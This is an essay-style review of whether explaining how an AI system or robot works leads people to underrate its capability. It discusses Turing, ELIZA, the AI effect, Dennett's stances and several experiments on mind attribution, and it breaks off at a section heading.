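# Does learning how a system works make people underrate what it can do?

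## What does it mean to underrate a system because one knows how it works?

People who learn how a computer program works often come to think less of it. They learn that a chess program is "just" searching through moves, a medical program is "just" applying rules, or a chatbot is "just" predicting the next word, and many conclude that the program cannot do much. This common observation combines two claims. The first is that learning how a program works lowers people's expectations of it, and the second is that those expectations are then too low, so the program goes on to do things people had ruled out. The claims need separate evidence, because an explanation could lower people's expectations and make them more accurate.

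A *mechanism description* is a true account of how a system works, at some level of detail. A *"just X" argument* is the inference that a system cannot do Y because it is only an X. *Capability* means what a system can reliably do, judged by its performance rather than its mechanism. To *underrate* a system is to predict less capability than it turns out to have.

### Turing and Weizenbaum

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing ended his report "Intelligent Machinery" with a section on intelligence as an "emotional concept". Whether we regard a thing as intelligent, he wrote, depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent, because one of them has found out its rules.

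The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, thinks that when Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, he meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how observers react to it, as with colour or beauty. She adds that this need not make intelligence arbitrary, since the object's own properties still matter, and so does who is a normal observer. She also quotes a 1952 broadcast in which Turing applied the point to people. He said that anyone who could see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain would regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. Seeing this would presumably not change how well the brain's owner played chess.

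Turing's condition was that we can both explain and predict the behaviour. Someone who can predict a machine's moves will not underrate it, because the predictions are right. To underrate it, a person must know in outline how it works but be unable to predict from that what it will do, as is roughly the case for anyone who has read a magazine article about chatbots.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar point at the start of *ELIZA*, the paper that introduced his conversation program. "It is said that to explain is to explain away," he wrote (Weizenbaum, 1966). Once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curiosity. Weizenbaum considered this reassessment useful to readers and wanted his paper to bring it about for his own program,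 remarking that "Few programs ever needed it more."

ELIZA looked up each word of a typed sentence, from left to right, in a dictionary of keywords and gave preference to keywords of higher rank. Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for putting the pieces back together. One template matched any sentence with "you" in it and "me" somewhere later. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program dropped the opening, kept the words between "you" and "me", and printed "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked the same way whatever those words meant. When the program found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or, under certain conditions, retrieved an earlier transformation.

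Weizenbaum's only serious scripts at the time imitated a certain kind of psychotherapist, for a practical reason. A therapist can reply "Tell me about boats" to a patient who mentions a long boat ride without seeming ignorant of boats, because the patient assumes the request has a purpose. Users credited the program with background knowledge and insight in the same way, and Weizenbaum held that the users supplied all of it. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he set out to build a platform for research into human–machine conversation, not to invent a chatbot.

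Someone who has read this description can predict ELIZA's replies better than someone who has only chatted with it. The therapist script contains no information about boats, so ELIZA will deflect a factual question about them. If a message has several sentences, ELIZA will reply to at most one, because the program deletes the rest. ELIZA is an early case in which an explanation correctly lowered people's opinion of a machine.

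### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, recalls in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody figured out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec, 2025, *The AI effect today*). This tendency to stop calling a feat intelligent once a machine can do it is usually called the *AI effect*. Wikipedia's *AI effect* traces the earliest known version of an old joke about it to the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who in 1970 described AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. McCorduck also noticed an "odd paradox" in which the fields that found a use for successful AI programs soon absorbed them, and the programs became "silent partners".

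The AI effect is not in itself underrating. McCorduck's critics could see that the program played good checkers, but they would not call it "thinking". McCorduck has called the central issue the "social, not scientific" definition of that word. Mark Halpern, in an essay for The American Scholar, starts from the claim of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a computing machine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Halpern draws two conclusions from this: a machine can never go beyond the instructions people are able to give it, and any task they can fully spell out is within its reach. He says this is why computers keep performing feats that look like thought while critics such as himself deny that any thinking is going on. A person with Halpern's view could still forecast every one of those feats correctly.

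Dismissing a feat because one knows how the system works becomes underrating only when somebody adds that the system can't achieve the next one. As Krašovec points out, the denials McCorduck described always come after the event. They make no predictions, so nobody can check them against later results.

They also give little evidence about the cause. When engineers get a machine to play checkers, the public learns at about the same time that a machine can do it and how it does it, and either discovery might change people's minds. Krašovec's own explanation gives the mechanism no special role. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so an able machine seems to them to require a self-awareness that they are sure it lacks. They resolve the conflict by denying that the machine is intelligent. Turing suspected that many of his opponents were simply reluctant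 to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, and Proudfoot reports that Turing thought such objections hardly needed refuting. Low expectations can even come from *not* knowing a mechanism. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus of this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that Dreyfus could not imagine how a particular algorithm would be carried out and took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job.

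The opposite error is the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to credit a simple program with more understanding than it has. Krašovec thinks the ELIZA effect was common when machines were weak and the AI effect is common now that they are strong. He supports this with examples, not measurements, and both errors probably occur in every period, sometimes in the same person. If people who know nothing about how a program works start with too high an opinion of it, an explanation that lowers their opinion may correct it rather than make them underrate the program.

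### What the explanations describe

Most of the argument has been about game-playing programs, expert systems and language models, and "how it works" means something different for each.

*Game search* means choosing a move by looking ahead. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It gives each final position a numerical score and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The checkers program Chinook, begun in 1989, shows how far this general kind of method can go. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* attributes Chinook's strength entirely to large memory and fast computation, with no attempt to imitate human players' strategic thinking. Marion Tinsley, who won every tournament he entered from 1950 to 1994, beat Chinook in 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws.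 In their 1994 rematch, they had drawn the first six games when Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

A *rule-based expert system* stores knowledge as if-then rules, which its builders usually collect from human specialists. A separate part of the program applies the rules whose conditions match the facts of a case, adds their conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it reaches an answer, such as a diagnosis, or no more rules apply.

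A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it in *next-token prediction* by adjusting those numbers over an enormous collection of text so that the network gives high probability to whatever piece of text comes next. They then usually carry out *post-training*, for instance by rewarding good answers. To write a reply, the system computes probabilities for the next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. "It predicts the next word" mostly describes what the developers trained the network to do and the form its output takes. Unlike "it searches through moves" or "it applies rules", it doesn't describe the procedure the network has learned to use.

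### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace electrical energy through the circuits until a move came out. That would work in principle, but in practice people use this stance mainly for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics, assumes that every part does its job, and follows the program's instructions. From the *intentional stance*, the player ascribes goals and information to the machine and works out the most rational move. Dennett notes that this last approach does not require the computer "really" to have beliefs, since the calculation is the same whatever one calls them.

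Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope, he argued, was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player. He added that an opponent could refuse to do this, but would then have to accept losing to it.

This helps to explain how a true description of a mechanism can mislead. A person who hears that a chess program "just searches" has taken up the design stance but can't use it to make predictions, because that requires having the program and following it through. Dennett also noted that a designer can describe the same computer as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. These *levels of description* are all accurate, but nobody could tell from "transistors and switches" whether the computer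 plays chess well.

The intentional stance can also fail, because it assumes good design, and Dennett warned that its predictions break down wherever the design has weaknesses. Anyone who treats ELIZA as an attentive listener who remembers what it hears will soon mispredict its replies. The design stance, which was hopeless for predicting the chess computer's moves, works very well for ELIZA because the program is a few pages of keyword rules.

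### Capability, mind and danger

Dennett's discussion of the chess computer set aside its consciousness and moral standing, and the same separation is necessary here. "How many of these hundred problems will it solve?" is a question about capability, and someone can check the answer. "Does it have beliefs or feelings?" is a question of *mind attribution*, for which no agreed test exists. The answer to "Could it do serious harm?" depends partly on capability, but also on how people use the system, what equipment they connect it to, and its *agency*, meaning its capacity to pursue goals and act on them. An extremely capable system can be harmless, as Chinook was, and a program that controls a hospital drug pump would be dangerous if it worked badly.

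People easily move from one of these judgements to another. Krašovec calls it a non sequitur to conclude that a machine lacks intelligence because it lacks self-awareness. Likewise, evidence that people make one judgement is not evidence that they make another. Someone who reads an account of language models and then decides that they have no feelings has not predicted anything about what they can do, and so has not underrated them in the sense used here.

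### How one could tell

Suppose researchers ask two groups of people what share of a set of tasks a system will complete. People who do not know how it works predict 80%, while people who have read an explanation of it predict 55%. The 25-point difference does not show that the explanation made anybody underrate the system, because the uninformed prediction may have been too high. Both predictions have to be compared with the system's actual success rate. If that rate is 60%, the explanation made predictions more accurate, since the uninformed group was 20 points too high and the informed group only 5 points too low. If it is 85%, the explanation made predictions less accurate, because the informed group was 30 points too low and the uninformed group only 5.

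The quantity that captures this is the *signed error*, the prediction minus the outcome:

e = p − y

where p is the predicted success rate and y the actual one. A positive value means overrating and a negative value means underrating. With predictions fixed at 80% and 55%, the verdict depends entirely on y:

| Actual success rate | Signed error, uninformed | Signed error, informed | Closer to the truth |
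| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | +40 | +15 | Informed |
| 60% | +20 | −5 | Informed |
| 70% | +10 | −15 | Uninformed |
| 85% | −5 | −30 | Uninformed |

The break-even point is 67.5%, halfway between the two predictions. The explanation improves accuracy below that point and reduces it above. In the 60% row, the informed group slightly underrates the system but is still much nearer the truth than the uninformed group. So we can tell from the sign of the error whether informed people underrate the system, but we have to compare the sizes of the two groups' errors to tell how the explanation affects accuracy. Averaging over tasks can also hide errors. A group that is 30 points too high on essay writing and 30 points too low on arithmetic has an average signed error of zero, even though it is wrong about both tasks. A study should therefore report the average size of the errors as well.

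An ideal experiment would randomly assign participants to read an explanation of how an AI system works or a control text. Comparing experts with novices cannot isolate the effect of this knowledge, because the two groups differ in many other ways; experts have probably used the systems more, for example. The control text should be equally long and about the same system, perhaps its history, so that the groups differ only in what they know about the mechanism. All participants would then predict the system's performance on specific tasks, which the researchers choose beforehand and which no participant has seen it attempt. The researchers would then run the system and measure the difference between its performance and the predictions. Asking participants to rate the system's intelligence from one to seven would not work, because there is no true value to compare the rating with. The researchers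 could also ask about later versions of the same kind of system, since people who use "just X" arguments often mean them to hold for every future X.

The experiment should also cover several systems, some weak and some strong. A text that only made readers less impressed, and so lowered every prediction by 25 points, would appear to improve their judgment in a study of ELIZA and worsen it in a study of Chinook. If an explanation really informs readers, their predictions should fall for ELIZA and stay high for Chinook.

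## What happens when people are told how a machine works?

Several researchers have explained a machine to one group of people and compared their opinion of it with another group's. None of the studies below asked participants to predict a system's performance and then checked the predictions, so none can show that an explanation made people underrate a machine. Most asked about mental abilities, such as whether a robot can think. They do show that an explanation often doesn't lower people's opinion of a machine.

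### A five-minute video about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, recruited 470 US adults who had no background in computing and said they knew little about AI. In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of just under 120. One group watched no video. Each of the others watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The researchers modelled these videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. All three had the same narrator, much the same introduction and a similar passage on how models learn from text.

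The machine video describes a mechanism, next-word prediction. The narrator shows how earlier words narrow the choice with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", in which "summer" and "to the" both suggest certain places. The model picks among several likely words, so it may write "beach" one time and "mountains" another. The tool video gives advice on writing requests. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who truly cares about you.

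Everyone then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The researchers statistically sorted these into cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering; emotional ones, which included having intentions and holding beliefs; and physiological ones. The companion video raised the cognitive ratings to 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups, and the emotional ratings to 2.15, against 1.62. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video had mentioned. Learning about next-word prediction from the machine video had no detectable effect on these ratings compared with watching no video.

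They also felt more positive about language models than the group without a video (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Learning the mechanism did not disenchant people in this study.

This is good evidence about the cognitive ratings, which had plenty of room to fall, but weaker evidence about the emotional ones, which already averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1 in the groups that did not see the companion video. The script also described the machine more favorably than many explanations do. The narrator calls one stage of the process "context understanding" and compares it with the way viewers would complete the sentence about summer. A drier account might have had a different effect.

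The ratings mix judgements about capability with judgements about minds, which we need to separate here. "Doing computations" is close to a capability, "being self-aware" is plainly about minds, and "reasoning about things" could be either. The machine video did not lower ratings for the cognitive group, which contains most of the items that resemble capabilities. But nobody can say whether that group's rating of 4.47 is too high or too low.

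Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.95, against 4.47 for those who had watched nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that information can have this effect whatever its content. Viewers in this study could become surer without changing their minds, which is a reason for caution about people who feel surer of their opinions on AI after hearing a short explanation of it.

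### Does the explanation change what people do?

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply from an invented language model called Theta. One question was whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. The researchers had prepared the replies so that half were correct and half incorrect, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. One reply begins by saying that more people have visited the trench and ends by saying that visits to the Moon are more common.

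The videos had no detectable effect on how often people gave Theta's answer, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. They did affect how people treated contradictions. Across all participants, agreement with Theta fell from 85% when a reply was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement fell from 87% to 57%. The explanation seems to have made people more alert to a visible fault without making them distrust the system in general.

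One would hope for this effect from a good explanation, but the experiment does not show that it made people more accurate. Theta's contradictory replies were correct as often as its consistent ones, so avoiding them would not have helped participants answer more questions correctly. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is presumably a better sign that something is wrong.

The second experiment confirmed that the companion video raised mind attribution and that the machine video did not detectably lower it. Average ratings on five cognitive capacities also fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025, although developers had released better models in the meantime. Chen and colleagues think growing familiarity may explain the drop. They had also switched from screening participants on knowledge of AI to screening them on use of language models, so the two samples may have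 differed from the start.

The other influence was Theta itself. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who used Theta's replies before rating language models gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The tool group showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference was not significant across everyone who had watched a video. Still, it makes sense that a few bad answers can make people sceptical for an hour, because bad answers, unlike a description of next-word prediction, are direct evidence of what a system can do.

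### Watching a robot choose what to do

While Chen's participants heard a general account of a kind of system, Robert Wortham and his colleagues at the University of Bath showed people one robot's decisions as it made them. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) reports a pilot study, and *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports the same data with a second experiment.

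Their robot was a small tracked vehicle that searched an enclosed space for humans. Its program had six "drives", ranked by priority, including "Sleep", "Detect Human", "Emergency Avoid" and "Roam". Each drive had a trigger. When the robot's sensors detected a nearby obstacle, for example, "Emergency Avoid" took over from "Roam", and the robot reversed a short way and turned. A computer display showed the drives and highlighted whichever was active.

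In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot online, and about half of them saw the display beside it. In the second, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, with the display switched on for some periods and off for others. The researchers asked what the robot was doing and why, and scored the answers from 0 to 6 for accuracy.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
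| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of understanding (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display clearly improved people's understanding. Online viewers who saw it were more likely to say that the robot was thinking, although the researchers had expected better understanding to make people use fewer mental terms for it. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.050), and the difference among the visitors in Bristol could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Across both experiments, 30 out of 50 people with the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 21 out of 50 without it. That difference is too small to establish that the display increased mind attribution, but it does not suggest that the display reduced it. Rated intelligence hardly changed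 in either experiment.

Wortham and colleagues suggest that people think of moving around a room as easy, and that observers were surprised when the explanation showed how much planning it took. The level of description may also matter. The display could have shown voltages in the motor circuits and been just as accurate, but it used terms like "Sleep" and "Detect Human", which we also use for animals and people.

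Even with the display, some people badly overestimated the robot. One participant with a scientific or technical degree wondered whether it was making a three-dimensional map and might be about to throw something into a bucket, neither of which it could do. If these observers had then predicted its behaviour, a better explanation would probably have made their predictions more modest and more accurate.

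### Telling children that a robot cannot think

The clearest case of an explanation lowering people's opinion of a machine comes from a study of Dutch schoolchildren. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine each spend about twelve minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. Nao said the same things to every child, but an experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half the children, chosen at random, what the robot lacked, for instance that robots have no favourite things, that Nao "can't be happy or sad", and that it could tell a riddle only because somebody had put the riddle into its computer. With the rest, she talked about other things, such as the dragons and witches in fairy tales.

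The children then answered questions about Nao, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in their answers that was associated with the explanation they had heard.

| What the questions measured | Heard other information | Heard what Nao lacks | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nao thinks, feels and chooses for itself | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
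| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| Nao is more like a machine than a human (1–9) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 8% |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| I feel close to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |

These are mostly measures of mind attribution and of the children's relationship with the robot. The largest effect is on statements that nearly repeat what the experimenter had said. She told the children that robots can't think on their own, and they then rated the statement "Nao can think for itself". Van Straten and colleagues noticed the overlap and checked the result with a second scale, where ratings also fell sharply, from 3.53 to 2.22. But one item on that scale was "Nao is like a machine", and the experimenter had called Nao a machine several times. When the children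 placed Nao on a line between a picture of people and a picture of a computer, the explanation shifted their placement by only one point out of nine, and they still put Nao closer to the middle than to the computer. Some of the large effects may therefore show that children can remember and repeat what an adult has just told them.

The children's feelings of closeness hardly changed. According to a University of Amsterdam summary (2021) of van Straten's doctoral research, children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its technical limits.

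Nothing here suggests that the children came to underrate Nao. The experimenter also demonstrated some of the robot's limits. When Nao asked about fries and pancakes, she encouraged the child to answer "pizza", and Nao could not respond properly. Later she turned it to face the wrong way, and it carried on as before. Children who concluded that Nao could not hold a real conversation were right, just as readers of Weizenbaum's paper were right about ELIZA.

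### Is it the mechanism or the denial?

Earlier researchers had told children about robots' machine nature and found no such effect. For *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues introduced a fluffy robot called Tega to 22 children aged three to seven. They called it a "new friend" with some children and "the robot" or "it" with others. The two groups' beliefs about the robot did not differ. Afterwards, 74% of the children said it could think, and all said it could be happy. Van Straten and colleagues describe two more studies. In one, by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children still credited a robot with feelings and free will after watching somebody program it. In the other, Turkle and colleagues explained a robot's technology to children and let them control the robot, and the children felt no less companionship with it.

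Van Straten's group offers two explanations for the difference. The earlier studies may have used cruder measures, such as group discussions or yes-or-no questions, which could miss a moderate change. Or the difference may come from what the children were told. The earlier researchers explained what a robot is or how it works, whereas van Straten's experimenter told children outright that the robot cannot think or feel.

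The denial alone may explain the whole effect. The results for adults fit this well, since neither Chen's machine video nor Wortham's display contained any denial, and neither detectably lowered mind attribution. The opposite message also had an effect, as viewers raised their ratings after Chen's companion video described language models as having empathy and understanding. If so, people mostly accept what they are told about a machine's mind, and a description of the mechanism alone doesn't change their view.

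Comparisons between these studies are a poor test of this idea, though, because the studies differ in many other ways. Kory Westlund's study had only 22 children, who were younger than van Straten's, and its "machine" introduction didn't explain how the robot worked. Van Straten's experiment can't separate the effect of describing a mechanism from the effect of denying an ability, because the script does both at once, as in "Robots can only say what is in their computer."

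*Transparent robots* (2023), a later study from Amsterdam, introduced 276 children aged eight to ten to a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The children who were told this trusted the robot less and, this time, also felt less close to it. Statistical analysis linked both effects to a weaker tendency to see the robot as humanlike. But the robot again gave the two pieces of information together, so this study does not separate their effects either.

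Learning how a machine works can make people attribute less of a mind to it, even when nobody says the machine has no mind. In *The wizard and I* (2022), researchers let some of 168 children see that a person was controlling a Nao robot remotely and hid this from the others. Children who knew about the operator thought the robot was less autonomous and less humanlike, though they felt just as close to it. However, remote control is an unusual mechanism because it gives children another person to credit with the robot's decisions. Learning that a chess program searches through moves doesn't give people anyone else to credit.

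An experiment with adults has a similar ambiguity. According to Kory Westlund and colleagues, Stenzel and colleagues told some participants that a humanoid robot was an active, intelligent agent and told others that it was a mechatronic device merely following commands. The first group attributed more intentionality to the robot. Without a third group that heard neither description, we can't tell whether the first description raised the attributions or the second lowered them.

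A proper test would have four groups: one told only how the machine works, one told only that it has no mind, one told both and one told neither. Until somebody runs one, the most reasonable view is that explicit statements about a machine's mind strongly affect what people say about its mind, and that most descriptions of mechanisms have little or no effect. This matters for everyday arguments about AI because people rarely hear the mechanism by itself. For example, "It just predicts the next word" includes a description and, in the word "just", a hint about what to conclude.

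### People who already know more

A short video or a few remarks cannot make anyone an expert, so researchers have studied how deeper knowledge affects people's views by comparing those who know more about AI with those who know less.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) measured AI literacy with objective tests. In Study 5, 1,000 people answered 17 multiple-choice questions about AI. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how magical AI seemed, how much awe and fear it inspired, and whether an AI algorithm was capable of seven tasks: composing a song, recommending a gift, playing the piano, writing a news article, driving a car, piloting a plane and recommending music.

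For each additional question people answered correctly, they rated AI 0.13 points less magical on average, and reported 0.14 points less awe and 0.09 points less fear. They also rated it 0.07 points more capable. The lower magic ratings are consistent with Weizenbaum's expectation that a program loses its magic once it is explained, but the people who knew more and found AI less magical did not, on average, think it could do less.

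Tully and colleagues' explanation is based on what people think a task requires. Somebody who knows little about AI may assume that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether people will find a joke funny. Somebody who knows more may realise that it can do this by finding patterns in data. The second person attributes less of a mind to the program but has no reason to doubt that it can do the task. This is almost the reverse of a "just X" argument, in which people treat the lack of a humanlike process as a reason to deny the ability.

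The paper is mainly about willingness to use AI, rather than views of its capability or mind. People with lower AI literacy were generally more willing to use it, even though in Study 5 they rated it as less capable and feared it more. In Study 7, with 1,006 participants, the pattern depended on the task. People with higher AI literacy were less willing to use AI for tasks like writing an opinion piece, but more willing to use it for tasks like checking facts. Willingness to use a machine is therefore a bad guide to how capable people think it is.

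These results are correlations, so they provide limited evidence about the effects of explanations. Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not change it, and people with high scores differ from others in many ways. In Study 3, for example, literacy had a correlation of 0.51 with general knowledge. Being impressed by what AI can do could also lead people to learn about it. The association is also weak, since the published statistics imply that literacy accounts for only about 2% of the variation in capability ratings.

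The tests also measured more than knowledge of how AI works, including knowledge of where companies use it. A person who follows the news may know that AI can drive a car, which would raise both their literacy score and their capability rating even if they didn't understand neural networks. Tully and colleagues say future research should test whether teaching people about AI changes their attitudes, and note that it is hard to change someone's literacy much in a short time.

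### What experts and the public think about AI minds

AI researchers are slightly more sceptical than the public that AI systems will have subjective experience in the near future, but less sceptical about the long run. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults. The median researcher put the chance that such a system would exist by 2034 at 25%, and the median member of the public at 30%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. If understanding the mechanism convinced people that a machine could not have a mind, researchers should be much more sceptical than everybody else.

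Like any comparison of experts with novices, this one cannot isolate the effect of knowing how a system works. It also concerns future systems, which may work differently from current ones. But it shows that people can know a lot about how AI works and still consider AI minds likely.

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that most of their US participants attributed at least some conscious experience to existing language models. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which discusses such findings, adds that people more familiar with AI made stronger attributions, where familiarity meant how often they used the systems. Frequent use gives people many fluent conversations but need not teach them anything about next-token prediction, so its effect could be quite different from that of an explanation.

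Surveys on this subject also disagree with one another. Lucius Caviola, who worked on the survey with Dreksler, says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. That is hard to reconcile with findings that the public gives it a 60% chance by 2100 and that a majority already sees a little of it in chatbots. The answers evidently depend a good deal on how researchers word the question. A change of wording may matter more than the ten-point difference between experts and the public, so that difference is weak evidence.

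### Why these results do not measure underrating

There is much more evidence about mind attribution than about judgements of capability, but one can't simply stand in for the other, because the two differed in several of these studies. Wortham's online viewers became more inclined to say that a robot was thinking, but no more inclined to call it intelligent. Tully's more knowledgeable participants saw AI as less magical but more capable. *The Embodied Hijack*, an article on how people respond to AI, describes an experiment in which people's trust in language models' advice was related differently to how much they attributed mental states to the models than to how intelligent they judged them to be.

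Tully's seven tasks come closest to measuring underrating, since each is something an AI system either can or cannot do. But to calculate signed errors, the researchers would have had to name a particular system and define success, for instance by asking how many of 20 flights an autopilot would complete without help from a human pilot.

People who haven't been told how a system works may also expect too much of it on some tasks. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, users tend to treat a language model's fluent writing as a sign of understanding, even when its results on unfamiliar kinds of problems suggest otherwise. Lower expectations could be more accurate on such problems.

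## Why might a mechanical explanation lower judgements of agency?

People's opinion of a machine changed little after Chen's machine video or Wortham's robot display, but van Straten's script, which included the explicit claim that a robot could not think, sharply lowered children's opinion of it. Describing a mechanism might still lower people's opinion under some conditions. Psychologists and philosophers have studied several processes that could have this effect, usually while investigating other questions, such as why people shout at computers or whether brain science threatens free will.

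Nearly all of their studies measure mind attribution or moral responsibility. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an influential scheme from a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, who asked people about the mental abilities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied in two main ways: how far people thought an entity could make plans and carry them out, which the researchers called agency, and how far they thought it could have sensations and feelings, which they called experience. Agency in this sense is different from capability, though the two sound similar, because people can lose to a chess program and still insist that it doesn't plan.

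### Seeing minds in what we cannot predict

A driver may pat the dashboard and plead with a car that won't start, but gives it no thought when it does. The psychologist Nicholas Epley uses roughly this example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* to show that people treat the same object as having a mind at some times but not others.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that people are more likely to see human qualities in a thing when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want company, and when they want to understand what the thing does. A mechanical explanation could satisfy that wish to understand, because somebody who can predict a machine from its workings no longer needs to suppose that it wants anything. This would give a motive for the reaction Turing described.

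*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010; summarised in Waytz, 2013, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*) tested whether people attribute more of a mind to less predictable machines. In one study, people attributed more of a mind to their computers the more often those computers malfunctioned, although people who already think of their computers as temperamental may remember more malfunctions. In three others, the researchers presented gadgets and robots that behaved either predictably or unpredictably, and participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones.

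The most useful study for this question varied people's motive to predict a robot while keeping the robot the same. Participants watched videos of the robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike than the others did. Wanting to predict a machine therefore seems to be enough to make people see more of a mind in it, though the paid group may also have watched more closely.

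As Waytz describes these experiments, the researchers never explained to participants how a machine worked. They made machines harder to predict, or made people more eager to predict them, and people then attributed more mind to the machines. This doesn't show that an explanation would make people attribute less. Waytz leaves that prediction to future research and supports it only indirectly, with studies in which people who felt powerful were more inclined to treat other people as objects.

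An earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson, which Waytz also describes, comes closer. Participants saw marbles that were moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely spoke of the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so significantly more often. But the people who controlled the magnet also knew how it moved the marbles, so either the control or the knowledge could explain the result. Children who learned that a person was operating a Nao robot were in a similar position, since they could also credit a person with its behaviour.

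If predictability is what matters, most short explanations of AI should have very little effect on judgements of agency. A person who has learned that a language model predicts the next word still can't predict its answer to a hard question. This fits with Chen's machine video having no detectable effect. Wortham's display fits less well, because it clearly improved people's understanding of what the robot was doing but made them no less inclined to say that it was thinking. However, Wortham's team measured only whether people understood the robot's actions while watching them, not whether they could predict the next one.

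People who can't explain a machine also don't have to attribute a mind to it. Smith and colleagues (2024) found that people shifted towards functional accounts when AI was hard to explain, and these accounts resemble Dennett's design stance more than his intentional stance. A puzzled user may conclude that a hidden filter, rather than a desire, caused a chatbot's behaviour. If so, explaining the chatbot wouldn't always stop users from attributing a mind to it, because they may not have done so in the first place.

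*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* notes that ascribing a mind to a thing can itself make it seem easier to predict. In another of Waytz and colleagues' studies, participants wrote about things such as a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a robot, describing some in human terms and others objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms. Waytz says nobody knows whether this feeling is accurate, and asks whether a player who treats a chess computer as a person is more likely to beat it. Dennett wrote in 1971 that treating the computer this way was the player's best hope of winning.

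On this account, mind attribution and judgements of capability can move in opposite directions. The owner of a computer that crashes every week may be more likely to say it has a mind of its own, but is unlikely to trust it with more work. If an engineer then explains the fault and fixes it, the computer will seem more capable and less like something with a mind.

### Explanations that leave the mind nothing to do

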